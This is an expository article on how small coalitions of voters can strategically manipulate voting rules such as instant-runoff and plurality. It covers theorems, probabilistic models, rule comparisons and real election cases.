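# Manipulation of voting rules by small coalitions: why a rule can resist large coalitions yet fail against tiny ones

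## What it means for a coalition to manipulate a vote

Strategic voting, which voting theorists usually call manipulation, means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. A common example is a minor candidate's supporter who votes instead for the front-runner they dislike less. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, cite Pliny the Younger and Ramon Llull as early writers on the practice. Systematic study began in the 1970s, when the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule gives some voter, in some election, a reason to lie.

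A voting rule that resists manipulation by large coalitions can still fail against small ones. On the usual definition, every member of a manipulating coalition has to prefer the new winner, and a larger group is less likely to agree on one. A few voters in a large electorate can therefore sometimes overturn a result that no large group could profitably change. These voters may even be a vanishing fraction of the electorate, meaning that their number grows more slowly than the number of voters n (like √n, say), so their share tends to zero. How worrying this is depends a good deal on what "overturn" means.

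### Rules, profiles and coalitions

A voting rule, or social choice function, picks one winner for every possible set of ballots. Each ballot here ranks all the candidates without ties, and a profile is the full list of ballots in one election. If f is the rule and P the profile, then f(P) is the winner. Under plurality, for example, f(P) is the candidate whom the most voters rank first. Plurality also needs a way to break ties, such as alphabetical order, so that it always picks one winner.

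A coalition is any set of voters who can choose their ballots jointly. Let P be a profile in which everyone votes honestly, and let Q be the profile that results when the coalition's members submit whatever rankings they like and everyone else's ballots stay the same. The coalition manipulates the rule f at P if every member, going by their true ranking in P, prefers f(Q) to f(P).

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) uses this definition, which requires every member of the coalition to gain. Since the rankings contain no ties, a member who does not gain from a change of winner loses by it, so nobody goes along out of indifference. The definition also lets some members keep their honest ballots, provided they too prefer the new winner, whereas Barberà, Berga and Moreno require each member to submit a changed ballot. This choice affects how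 large a manipulating coalition can be, but not whether some coalition can manipulate at a given profile, because one can always drop the members who changed nothing.

The definition also strongly favors the coalition by assuming that the other voters do not react and that the manipulators know exactly how those voters will vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes this full-information assumption as unrealistic in general, though reasonable for a small committee or for an election with good opinion polls.

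### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if no single voter can manipulate it at any profile, and group strategy-proof if no coalition of any size can. Every group strategy-proof rule is also strategy-proof, because a single voter is a coalition of one.

Even a single voter can manipulate Borda's rule, which scores candidates by their positions on all the ballots. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives an example with two voters and four candidates, in which positions are summed and the lowest score wins. One voter ranks the candidates a, b, c, d and the other ranks them c, a, d, b. Candidate a scores 1 + 2 = 3 and beats c, who scores 3 + 1 = 4. If the second voter instead submits c, d, b, a, moving a to last place, a's score rises to 5 while c's stays at 4, so c, the second voter's first choice, wins.

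Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that such examples are nearly unavoidable. Suppose that voters may submit any ranking and that at least three candidates can each win at some profile. Then either a single voter can manipulate the rule at some profile, or the rule is a dictatorship, in which the winner is always the possible winner that one fixed voter ranks highest.

Both conditions are necessary. Mossel and Rácz (2011) note in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* that if only two candidates can ever win, a rule need only be monotone to resist manipulation by a single voter. A rule is monotone if a voter who moves a candidate up never makes that candidate lose by doing so. With two possible winners and finitely many voters, a rule that is safe from individuals is also safe from coalitions. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with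 indifference* (2020) describes this result as well known and notes that it fails when the electorate is infinite.

When there are three or more candidates and voters may rank them in any order, strategy-proofness and group strategy-proofness are equivalent, although the second is stronger in general. Only dictatorships are strategy-proof, and Arribillaga and colleagues give a short argument that dictatorships are also group strategy-proof. A coalition that changes the winner under a dictatorship must include the dictator, who already has their favourite and so cannot gain.

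Both are therefore poor tools for comparing rules that anyone would want to use. Plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting all fail, even against a coalition of one. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one manipulable profile exists, and that profile might be a rare exception (though later quantitative versions put a lower bound on how common such profiles are). Telling a sturdy rule from a fragile one requires a finer measure, such as how often a coalition can manipulate the rule or how many voters it needs.

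### When safety from individuals brings safety from groups

The theorem's conclusion can fail when voters' rankings are restricted. The classic case is single-peaked preferences, where the candidates can be placed on a line, such as the political spectrum from left to right. A voter's ranking is single-peaked if the voter has a favourite position on the line and, among candidates on the same side of it, prefers those nearer to it. If every voter's ranking is single-peaked, electing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof and non-dictatorial.

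The median rule is also group strategy-proof. Suppose the median is at m and a coalition wants to move the result to the left. Voters whose favourites lie at m or to its right prefer m to any point on its left, so none of them can belong to the coalition. They therefore still vote honestly, and there are enough of them to keep the median from moving left of m, however the coalition votes. By symmetry, no coalition can gain by moving the result to the right.

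Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if a strategy-proof rule in this setting treats voters alike and can elect any candidate, it elects the median of the n voters' favourites and n − 1 fixed positions. The argument just given also covers these rules, since the fixed positions never move. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) notes that when preferences are single-peaked, every strategy-proof rule that can elect any candidate is also group strategy-proof.

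Restricting the rankings does not always have this effect. Barberà, Berga and Moreno describe a club that uses a quota to choose new members. Three voters each approve some of three applicants, and anyone with at least two approvals gets in. The formal "candidates" are the possible sets of new members. Suppose preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants a particular applicant does not depend on who else gets in. Then no single voter can gain by lying, because a voter's approval of an applicant affects only whether that applicant gets in. Suppose also that voter 1 likes applicants 1 and 2, voter 2 likes applicants 2 and 3, and voter 3 likes applicants 1 and 3, and that each voter dislikes the remaining applicant enough to prefer admitting nobody to admitting all three. If everyone votes honestly, each applicant receives two approvals and all three get in. All three voters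 would have preferred to admit nobody, which they could have done by approving no one.

Two voters can be enough to manipulate a rule that no single voter can. If voters 1 and 2 both approve only applicant 2, then applicants 1 and 3 have one approval each and fail. Voter 1 gives up applicant 1 to be rid of applicant 3, while voter 2 gives up applicant 3 to be rid of applicant 1, and both are better off than under honest voting. Voter 3 is left with the one applicant they oppose.

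The median and the quota differ in their resistance to coalitions because of the rankings voters are permitted to hold, not because of the rules themselves. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) and *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2007) each give a condition on the set of permitted rankings which guarantees that every strategy-proof rule on that set is also group strategy-proof. These results are of little use for ordinary elections, where a voter may hold any ranking, because the only rules they could apply to there are dictatorships.

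### Gaining, swaying and forcing

Suppose a plurality election has 10,000 voters, of whom 4,000 rank A first, 3,500 rank B first and 2,500 rank C first, and ties go to A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins. How many voters would have to vote dishonestly to elect B instead?

If any voters may change their ballots, the answer is 251. A voter who moves from A to B takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so 251 moves leave A with 3,749 votes and B with 3,751. Fewer moves are not enough, because each ballot can close the gap by at most two votes. But these 251 voters all rank A first, so they have replaced their favourite with someone they like less. This could happen because of a mistake, a bribe or a faulty machine, but it is not manipulation in the sense defined above.

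For a coalition to gain by electing B, its members must prefer B to A. B's 3,500 supporters already vote for B, so the extra votes must come from C supporters who rank B second. Each of them who switches adds a vote to B but takes none from A, so the coalition needs 501 of them to bring B to 4,001. A coalition could instead elect C, but that would take 1,501 B supporters who rank C second. If both groups are too small, no coalition of any size can manipulate this election, even though changing 251 ballots could still reverse the result.

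A group needs 5,001 members to guarantee that B wins, because the other 4,999 voters might all vote for A.

The smallest coalition in this election therefore has 251, 501 or 5,001 members, depending on what it must be able to do. A coalition can *sway* an election if, given how the others voted, it can change the winner, whether or not it gains. It can *manipulate* the election if, given how the others voted, it can change the winner to someone every member truly prefers. It can *force* a candidate's victory if its members can cast ballots that make that candidate win however the others vote. Claims about the power of small groups often confuse these abilities, which is misleading because only the third does not depend on how others vote. The 501 C supporters succeed only because 3,500 other people are voting for B, and their plan would fail if B's support collapsed.

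Swaying is by far the easiest of the three. Unless a rule always elects the same candidate, there is some election in which a single voter can sway the result. If we turn one profile into another with a different winner by changing one ballot at a time, the winner must change at some step, and the voter whose ballot changed at that step made the difference. The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must be altered to change the winner. It is 251 in the example. *How Likely A Coalition of Voters Can Influence A Large Election?*, an earlier version of Xia's *The Impact of a Coalition*, observes that any rule with more than one possible winner has elections with a margin of victory of one. The practical importance of such elections depends on how often they occur.

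### Why a larger coalition is not always a stronger one

If a coalition can sway an election, it can still do so after another voter joins, because the new member can keep voting as before. The same holds for forcing. Manipulation is different because every member must prefer the new winner. A coalition that can replace A with B can still manipulate after adding voters who prefer B to A, since they can keep their honest ballots. If it adds a voter who prefers A, it is no longer a manipulating coalition for B.

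In the plurality example, this limits the size of a successful coalition. A's 4,000 supporters already have their favourite, so none of them can gain from a change of winner, and any group of more than 6,000 voters must include at least one of them. Manipulating coalitions can therefore have from 501 to 6,000 members, though they can reach 6,000 only if every C supporter prefers B to A, or every B supporter prefers C to A. Large groups well below this limit mostly fail too. A thousand voters picked at random would include about 400 of A's supporters, so unlike the 501, they would have no common interest in changing the winner.

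The largest possible coalition is the whole electorate. A rule is efficient if it never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. The whole electorate can never manipulate an efficient rule, because every voter would have to prefer the new winner to the original one. Conversely, if every candidate can win under a rule and the whole electorate cannot manipulate it, the rule is efficient. Otherwise, everyone could prefer some candidate B to the winner, and they could agree to submit votes that elect B. In the analysis of Arribillaga and colleagues, protection against the whole electorate is therefore equivalent to efficiency, which is a weak requirement. Plurality meets it because at least one voter always ranks the winner first, so the voters can't all prefer someone else. The club's quota rule was not efficient, which is why all three of its voters had a reason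 to lie together.

Immunity to the very largest coalitions is therefore weak evidence about a rule. It may reflect only the fact that large groups disagree.

### ε-manipulability

Hechler, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Manipulation in Voting Theory*, a student research report from the Illinois Geometry Lab, turned swaying into a measure of rules. They describe an election by the share of the electorate that casts each type of ballot. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so an election is a list of six shares (x₁, …, x₆) that add up to 1. The election is *ε-manipulable* if there is another list (y₁, …, y₆) which has a different winner and satisfies

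|xᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

An election is ε-manipulable if changing the share of each ballot type by at most ε can change the winner. The *ε-manipulability* of a voting rule is the proportion of all elections that are ε-manipulable under it. A high proportion means that many elections are close to a change of winner. Plurality had the lowest ε-manipulability of the rules the students simulated.

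In the plurality example, A starts with a share of 0.40 and B with 0.35. Two ballot types put A first, A-B-C and A-C-B, and two put B first. If each A-first type loses ε and each B-first type gains ε, A's share falls to 0.40 − 2ε and B's rises to 0.35 + 2ε, so B overtakes A once ε exceeds 0.0125. In whole voters, this requires moving 126 ballots from one A-first type and 125 from the other, about 1.25% of the electorate from each and 251 ballots in all. Provided each A-first type has that many voters to lose, the election is ε-manipulable for ε = 0.0126 but not for ε = 0.012.

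The number ε limits the change in the share of each ballot type, not the size of the coalition. With six types, three can each shrink by ε while the other three grow, so up to 3ε of the electorate may be changing its vote. The definition applies only to rules that depend on shares alone, which excludes rules with districts, where it also matters who casts each ballot. Most important, the definition does not require anyone to gain from the change. The 251 voters who make the example ε-manipulable all lose by it, so "ε-close" might have been a better term.

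Hechler and colleagues seem to be alone in using the term in this sense, and elsewhere in the theory of manipulation ε has quite different meanings. The closest related definition would limit the coalition to at most εn voters, all of whom prefer the new winner. In the example, such a coalition needs 501 of the 10,000 voters, so ε must be at least 0.0501, four times the figure above. For rules that depend only on each ballot type's share of the vote, an election that εn voters can manipulate is also ε-manipulable, because they change no ballot type's share by more than ε. The converse fails whenever the voters who could change the result are content with it.

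Mossel and Rácz use ε to measure a distance between rules. They call a rule ε-far from the non-manipulable rules if turning it into a rule that no single voter can manipulate would require changing its winner on at least a fraction ε of all profiles. For example, a rule that picks one particular voter's top choice on 99% of profiles is at most 0.01 away from a dictatorship, whichever winners it picks on the rest. The definition does not involve coalitions or election margins.

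Economists also use ε to measure the incentive to lie. A mechanism is ε-approximately strategy-proof if no participant can raise their utility by more than ε by lying, and *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) defines a mechanism's "manipulability" as the smallest ε for which this holds. This is the closest competing definition of the word, but it requires numerical utilities, which ranked ballots don't provide. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by counting how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would have to be added to the election to benefit that voter as much as their best lie would.

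### Two models of a random electorate

To say how often a coalition can sway or manipulate a vote, we have to assume something about which profiles are likely. The most common assumption is Impartial Culture, under which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The model is used as a benchmark, not as a description of real voters. It gives no candidate an advantage, so only chance determines how close the result is.

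Large elections under Impartial Culture are very close. With three candidates and 10,000 voters, each candidate gets about 3,333 first places on average, with a standard deviation of only 47, so the model would practically never produce the 4,000, 3,500 and 2,500 of the example. Hechler and colleagues say they assume Impartial Culture, but one of their methods computes volumes in the space of all possible share lists, which amounts to treating every list as equally likely. Under true Impartial Culture, the shares of the six possible rankings in a large electorate would all be close to one sixth. For any fixed ε, almost every election would then be ε-manipulable under both plurality and Borda, so the measure could not distinguish the two rules.

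Perturbed Culture modifies Impartial Culture to favour one candidate. Each voter adopts the same favoured ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. All voters agree when θ = 1, and the model approaches Impartial Culture as θ falls to zero. Durand uses this model in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* to study how three common rules behave as the electorate grows.

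Even a small θ gives the favoured candidate an expected lead of θn votes over each rival, which grows in proportion to the electorate. If θ is 0.1 and there are three candidates, the favourite gets 40% of first places on average and the others 30% each. Under Impartial Culture, the typical gap between candidates grows only like √n. A coalition whose share of the electorate tends to zero may be able to close such a gap, but under plurality it cannot close a lead that grows like θn.

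## Instant-runoff voting: three voters out of 100,000

Instant-runoff voting, usually called ranked-choice voting in the United States, counts ballots in rounds. In each round, every ballot counts for the candidate it ranks highest among those still in the race. The candidate with the fewest votes is then eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate it ranks. The last candidate left wins.

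Suppose there are 100,000 voters and three candidates:

- 37,000 voters rank A, B, C.
- 31,501 voters rank B, A, C.
- 31,499 voters rank C, B, A.

If everyone votes honestly, C has two fewer first-place votes than B and drops out. All of C's voters rank B second, so B beats A in the final round by 63,000 to 37,000.

Now suppose three of A's supporters submit the ranking C, A, B. C rises to 31,502 votes, one ahead of B, so B drops out instead. B's ballots rank A second, and A beats C by 68,498 to 31,502. By voting for the candidate they like least, the three have replaced their second choice with their first. (Two of them could only have produced a tie between B and C.)

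No large coalition could have gained this way. B is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers B to each rival: 63,000 of the 100,000 voters prefer B to A, and 68,501 prefer B to C. Any coalition with more than 37% of the electorate therefore includes someone who would be worse off if A or C won instead.

Large groups have the power to change the result here but lack the motive. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016), in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, note that under most common rules, including instant-runoff, any majority that knows the other ballots can elect whomever it likes. C's 31,499 supporters would all like to replace B with C but lack the power, because they already rank C first and C would lose a final against either rival.

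### The order of elimination

B would beat either opponent in the final round but leads C by only two votes for a place in it. A's supporters can't change the minds of the 63,000 voters who prefer B to A, but they can choose A's opponent by helping C overtake B. *Monotonicity and non-monotonicity at PR-STV elections* describes the same manoeuvre in a multi-seat relative of instant-runoff, in which a candidate diverts some support to a second candidate to eliminate a third whose voters rank the first above the second. A wins here because three voters moved A down, which could not happen under a monotone rule.

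A close elimination is not enough to let a small coalition manipulate the result. Suppose B's supporters ranked C second instead of A. The honest result would be the same, but if three of A's supporters voted for C, B would be eliminated and B's ballots would pass to C, the three voters' last choice, who would beat A by 63,003 to 36,997. C's supporters would prefer that result, but they already rank C first and can't bring about B's elimination on their own. No coalition can manipulate this version of the election, even though moving two ballots from B to C would change the winner.

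The original election is vulnerable because the gap is narrow and the second choices are lopsided, with C's ballots going to B and B's going to A. The Tally Room, an Australian elections website, describes the same pattern in Australian seats. When preferences flow asymmetrically, two candidates can compete closely for second place even though only one of them could go on to win.

The plan can fail if too many of A's supporters join in. It works if between 3 and 5,498 of them put C first. If 5,500 do, A falls behind B and drops out, and B wins after all. If 18,502 or more do, C has an outright majority, and A's supporters get the candidate they like least. A coalition of all 37,000 could still succeed, but most of its members would have to keep voting honestly.

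The final count does not show how few votes could change the result. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) defines the last-round margin as half the difference between the final two candidates' tallies, rounded up, which is 13,000 votes here, while the true margin of victory is two. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) notes that many jurisdictions order an automatic recount only when the last-round margin is small, so an election like this one would not trigger one there.

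Condorcet-IRV and maximin would also elect B, but manipulating them would take far more voters. Condorcet-IRV elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant-runoff. The three voters would fail under this rule because B still beats both rivals on the ballots they cast. A's supporters would first have to eliminate B's majority over C, and 18,501 of them would have to rank C above B to do so. Maximin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head total is highest. A's worst total is 37,000, so roughly 31,500 of A's supporters would have to rank C above B to lower B's total against C from 68,501 to about that level.

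All three rules are therefore manipulable in this election, but only instant-runoff is manipulable by just a few voters. Durand and colleagues show that for most common rules that sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner, adding a provision to elect that candidate strictly reduces the set of manipulable elections. This election remains manipulable with the provision, but the number of conspirators needed is about 6,000 times larger.

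### The Super Condorcet Winner

What would have protected B? Durand gives a condition that makes an instant-runoff election immune to coalitions of every size. Take any set K of two or more candidates that includes candidate c, and count how many of the n voters rank c highest within K. Candidate c is a *Super Condorcet Winner* if, for every such set,

(number of voters who rank c highest within K) > n / |K|,

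where |K| is the number of candidates in K. The right-hand side is the average number of first places when only the candidates in K are running. For sets of two candidates, the condition says only that c is a Condorcet winner. Larger sets add the requirement that c also have above-average support as a first choice.

B is a Condorcet winner but not a Super Condorcet Winner. It meets the condition in both pairs, with 63,000 votes against A and 68,501 against C, where it needs more than 50,000. Among all three candidates, it needs more than 33,333 first places and has only 31,501.

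A coalition cannot make another candidate d win in place of a Super Condorcet Winner c. To do so, it would need c to drop out in some round while d is still in the race. Let K be the set of candidates in that round. Every voter who truly ranks c highest within K prefers c to d, so none of them would change their ballot to help d. Their ballots alone give c more than the average of n / |K| votes. The candidate who drops out has the fewest votes, and the lowest score can't be above the average, so c can't drop out.

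This argument doesn't depend on the size of the coalition. The three voters in the example succeeded by raising C's total above B's, which was possible only because B's total was below average. They couldn't have taken any votes from B.

Suppose instead that 1,833 of C's supporters sincerely ranked B first. The first-round totals would then be 37,000 for A, 33,334 for B and 29,666 for C. B could be eliminated only if A and C each had at least as many votes as B. That would take at least 66,668 votes, and A and C have 66,666 between them. If enough of A's supporters switched to C for C to pass B, A would finish last.

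The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the version where B's supporters ranked C second, B was also below average, yet no coalition could gain.

### How strong a favourite each rule needs

Under Perturbed Culture, let c be the candidate at the top of the favoured ranking, which each voter adopts with probability θ. In any set of k candidates that includes c, the expected share of voters who rank c highest is

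θ + (1 − θ)/k,

which exceeds the average share, 1/k, by θ(1 − 1/k). This is positive for every θ above zero. By the law of large numbers, the actual shares in a large electorate are close to the expected ones, so c is almost certainly a Super Condorcet Winner. Durand concludes that for any θ > 0, however small, the probability that some coalition can manipulate an instant-runoff election tends to zero as the electorate grows, and does so exponentially fast.

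Even a slight advantage matters in an electorate of 100,000. With three candidates and θ = 0.01, the favourite expects about 34,000 first places, against an average of 33,333, and 50,500 votes in each head-to-head contest, about three standard deviations above half. The favourite is then a Super Condorcet Winner well over 99% of the time, which protects against manipulation. This protection disappears at θ = 0, which is Impartial Culture. There, the probability of manipulation seems to settle strictly between 0 and 1 as the electorate grows, though the proof covers only three candidates.

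A large electorate drawn from the Perturbed Culture model would almost never look like the example above. The model has a single favourite, with all the other candidates well behind, so close eliminations take place among candidates who would lose anyway. In the example, the Condorcet winner had the second-most first-place votes, and fewer than the average per candidate. A real electorate with three strong candidates might look like that.

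Plurality with runoff puts the two candidates with the most first places into a final. With three candidates, this is the same as instant-runoff. With more, it is easier to manipulate, because a coalition needs only to push the favourite into third place, not last. Suppose the coalition wants to elect d and picks another candidate, e, as d's opponent in the final. Both d and e must overtake the favourite, whose share of first places is θ + (1 − θ)/m when there are m candidates. The voters who prefer the favourite to d give d nothing and give e a share of (1 − θ)/(2m). Everything else has to come from the voters who prefer d to the favourite, whose share is (1 − θ)/2. There are enough of them only if

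2[θ + (1 − θ)/m] − (1 − θ)/(2m) ≤ (1 − θ)/2,

which simplifies to θ ≤ (m − 3)/(5m − 3). Durand proves that this value is a sharp threshold. In large electorates, some coalition can almost surely manipulate the election when θ is below it, and almost surely none can when θ is above it. The threshold is 0 for three candidates and 1/17 for four, and it approaches 1/5 as the number of candidates grows.

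*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extended the analysis to the other standard rules for ranked ballots. With a lower threshold, a weaker favourite is enough to make the election safe.

| Rules | Threshold for m candidates | With five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff, Condorcet-IRV | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 0.09 |
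| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 0.14 |
| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 0.20 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 0.29 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 0.38 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 0.50 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 |

The three families in the middle, from Maximin to Copeland, contain Condorcet rules, which always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one and differ in how they choose a winner otherwise. Slater's threshold holds with four or more candidates and Copeland's with five or more, because with fewer the threshold depends on how the rule breaks ties. Of the last four rules, Coombs eliminates the candidate with the most last places in each round, Bucklin compares candidates' median positions, and Veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places. With five candidates, Plurality's threshold lies between those of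 the Baldwin and Black families.

Two of the Condorcet thresholds are easy to derive. Under maximin, a coalition that wants to replace the favourite c with d can't improve d's total against c, which is (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. It can only try to lower c's total against some third candidate e to that level by ranking e above c. The voters who prefer c to both d and e won't cooperate, and their share, θ + (1 − θ)/3, exceeds (1 − θ)/2 exactly when θ > 1/7.

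Black's rule elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner. This makes the coalition's first task easier, because it only has to stop c from having a majority against e. The coalition fails if θ + (1 − θ)/3 exceeds one half, which happens when θ > 1/4. A candidate who keeps a majority against every rival in this way is safe under every Condorcet rule, so no Condorcet rule can have a worse threshold than 1/4.

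### Film ratings and election ballots

Durand tested the theory on Netflix users' film ratings, with the films as candidates, and on ballots from 162 real elections, provided by FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting. Making several slightly different random versions of each original produced 11,215 profiles from 2,243 Netflix originals and 10,044 profiles from the elections. The political evidence therefore still rests on 162 elections.

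| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Profiles with a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Profiles in which no coalition can manipulate instant-runoff | 95.87% | 96.30% |

About 4% of the profiles in each set could be manipulated. Nearly all the others had a Super Condorcet Winner, so this condition accounts for most of the rule's resistance to manipulation in practice as well as in the model.

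In the later study, Durand used the same data to compare rules. In the Netflix data, a coalition could manipulate instant-runoff in fewer than 12% of profiles for every number of candidates from 3 to 11. Among profiles with at least five candidates, the rates differed by less than half a percentage point within the Maximin family and within the Baldwin family in both datasets, apart from some profiles that the software could not settle for Dodgson's rule. With five candidates, the order of the thresholds closely matched the order of the measured rates, with Bucklin and Coombs as the main exceptions. The theory predicts that plurality with runoff becomes as manipulable as the Maximin family at nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight.

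Many voters in the FairVote data ranked only a few candidates, and Durand completed their ballots at random. Lower preferences decide who benefits when a candidate is eliminated, so the results for individual close elections may depend on these random rankings.

These rates also do not measure coalition size. An election counts as manipulable whether manipulating it takes three voters or 30,000, so the 100,000-voter example would count equally against instant-runoff and maximin. Instant-runoff is manipulable in fewer elections, but manipulating it in those elections does not necessarily take more voters.

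### Close eliminations in real elections

The 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California, closely resembles the example. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reports 10,015 first-place votes for Nick Resnick, 8,227 for Mike Hutchinson and 8,190 for Pecolia Manigo. Manigo was eliminated, 37 votes behind Hutchinson, who then beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. If 38 voters who ranked Resnick first, Manigo second and Hutchinson last had put Manigo first instead, Hutchinson would have been eliminated and Resnick would have won. Those 38 are about 0.14% of the 26,432 voters.

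McCune says the trick would work with up to 598 such voters, but the limit appears to be 299. Resnick would beat Manigo by 599 votes in an honest final, and each ballot that moves from Resnick to Manigo narrows that lead by two, so Manigo would win if 300 or more moved. These voters also preferred Manigo to Hutchinson, so unlike A's supporters in the example, they would not have been worse off if too many of them had used the trick.

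Nobody seems to have tried this, but a mistake at the same weak point had much the same effect. The counting software was set up wrongly and excluded 235 ballots from the first round because their first ranking was blank or went to a write-in candidate. This put Hutchinson behind Manigo, so Hutchinson was eliminated and officials declared Resnick the winner. Resnick had already taken office when the county announced the error, and later resigned.

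Such cases are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, searched 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-round majority. In two of them (1.1%), a losing candidate could have won if some supporters had ranked that candidate lower, as in the example. In seven (3.8%), a group of voters could have elected someone they preferred to the winner by moving that candidate to first place. Only eight elections had any of the paradoxes the study looked for, including these two, apart from winners who fell short of a majority because ballots ran out of rankings. The search could have missed cases, so the true figures may be a little higher, but at least 100 other elections had a first-round majority and so could not have had these problems.

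The risk is much higher in close three-way races, where *Monotonicity Failure in IRV Elections with Three Candidates* (2012) finds that monotonicity failures are a substantial problem. This fits Durand's condition, since the winner of such a race can easily have less than a third of first-place votes.

*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) looked at extra ballots instead of dishonest ones. In the 100,000-voter example, A would need 26,001 new supporters to beat B in the final, but could win with only three new voters who ranked C first and A second. The study examined 106 single-winner elections in New York City and Alaska. For additions of less than 20% of the vote, the most efficient way to help a candidate was always to add ballots for that candidate.

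Even when a coalition has an opportunity to manipulate the result, it would need very good information about which candidates are close to elimination, where those candidates' ballots would go next and how many other people are trying the same thing. In a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, Joel Engardio lost to Myrna Melgar in the final round. Graham-Squire and McCune show that Engardio would have won if 800 of his supporters had ranked Vilaska Nguyen first, because Melgar would then have been eliminated. Their figures imply that the number had to be between 798 and 802. With fewer, Melgar would have survived, and with more, Engardio would have lost the final to Nguyen.

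In the 100,000-voter example, the decisive gap is 0.002% of the electorate, but an opinion poll of 1,000 people can easily be wrong by two or three percentage points. A's supporters could allow for this error by acting in larger numbers. If 2,700 of them voted for C, the plan would work as long as B led C by no more than 2,699 votes. But that would mean persuading 7% of A's supporters, rather than three of them, to vote for the candidate they like least.

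Graham-Squire and McCune think voters could realistically have worked out the right strategy in only one of the elections they studied, the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House. The Democrat Mary Peltola beat the Republican Sarah Palin in the final round after another Republican, Nick Begich, had been eliminated. Begich would have beaten either of them head-to-head. According to the study, 5,400 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have elected Begich by reversing the two. Since each reversal closes the gap between Palin and Begich by two votes, 2,583 voters, or 1.4% of the electorate, would have been enough. Three months later the same three candidates ran again, with a fourth who received less than 2% of the vote. Voters had the full results of the first election, but Palin's and Begich's supporters did not noticeably change how they voted. Palin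 again finished ahead of Begich, and Peltola won by a wider margin.

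## Plurality with three or more candidates: coalitions of about the square root of the electorate

Plurality has only one round, so a coalition has no eliminations to exploit and must close the gap between the winner and another candidate directly. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, that took 501 of C's supporters, about 5% of the electorate. A vanishing fraction of the voters could close the gap only if the top two candidates finished extremely close together, as they nearly always do under Impartial Culture.

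### How close the top two finish

Suppose 1,000,000 voters rank A, B and C under Impartial Culture. Each voter is equally likely to rank A, B or C first, and so raises A's lead over B by one vote, lowers it by one vote or leaves it alone, with probability 1/3 each. One voter's effect on the lead has mean 0 and variance 2/3. Because the voters choose independently, the variances add up, and the standard deviation of A's lead over B is

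√(2n/3) = √666,667 ≈ 816 votes.

Each candidate gets about 333,333 first places, so a lead of this size is a quarter of one percent of a candidate's total.

Say that A finishes first, B second and C third. As in the earlier example, the only voters who can help B and would gain by it are those who rank C first and B second, about 167,000 people here, and each of them who switches closes the gap by one vote. The smallest manipulating coalition is therefore as large as A's lead over B, plus one if A wins ties. (A coalition could try to elect C, but C is further behind.)

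Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, worked out how this smallest coalition varies from one election to the next. With m candidates and a large electorate, its size divided by √n has approximately the same distribution as

(Z₁ − Z₂) / √m,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the largest and second-largest of m independent standard normal variables. For three candidates and a million voters, this gives an average of about 490 voters, or 0.05% of the electorate. It also gives the proportion of elections that a coalition of limited size can manipulate:

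| Largest coalition allowed | Share of the electorate | Elections some such coalition can manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the members did not have to gain, about half as many would be enough.

Adding candidates shrinks the smallest coalition further. The average falls to about 370 voters with four candidates and 170 with ten, partly because each candidate's total varies less and partly because the top two of ten candidates tend to be closer together than the top two of three.

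These proportions depend only on the coalition's size divided by √n. A coalition of √n voters is large enough in 89% of three-candidate elections, whether that means 100 voters out of 10,000 (1%), 1,000 out of a million (0.1%) or 10,000 out of 100 million (0.01%).

### Safe from one voter, but not from √n

Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured in the 1970s that individual manipulation would become less likely as electorates grew. *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies* (Pazner and Wesley, 1975; journal publication 1978) confirmed this for plurality. In 1979, Bezalel Peleg extended the result to a broad class of rules that give points for positions on the ballot. Peleg also showed that if a coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, the probability that it can change the result tends to zero.

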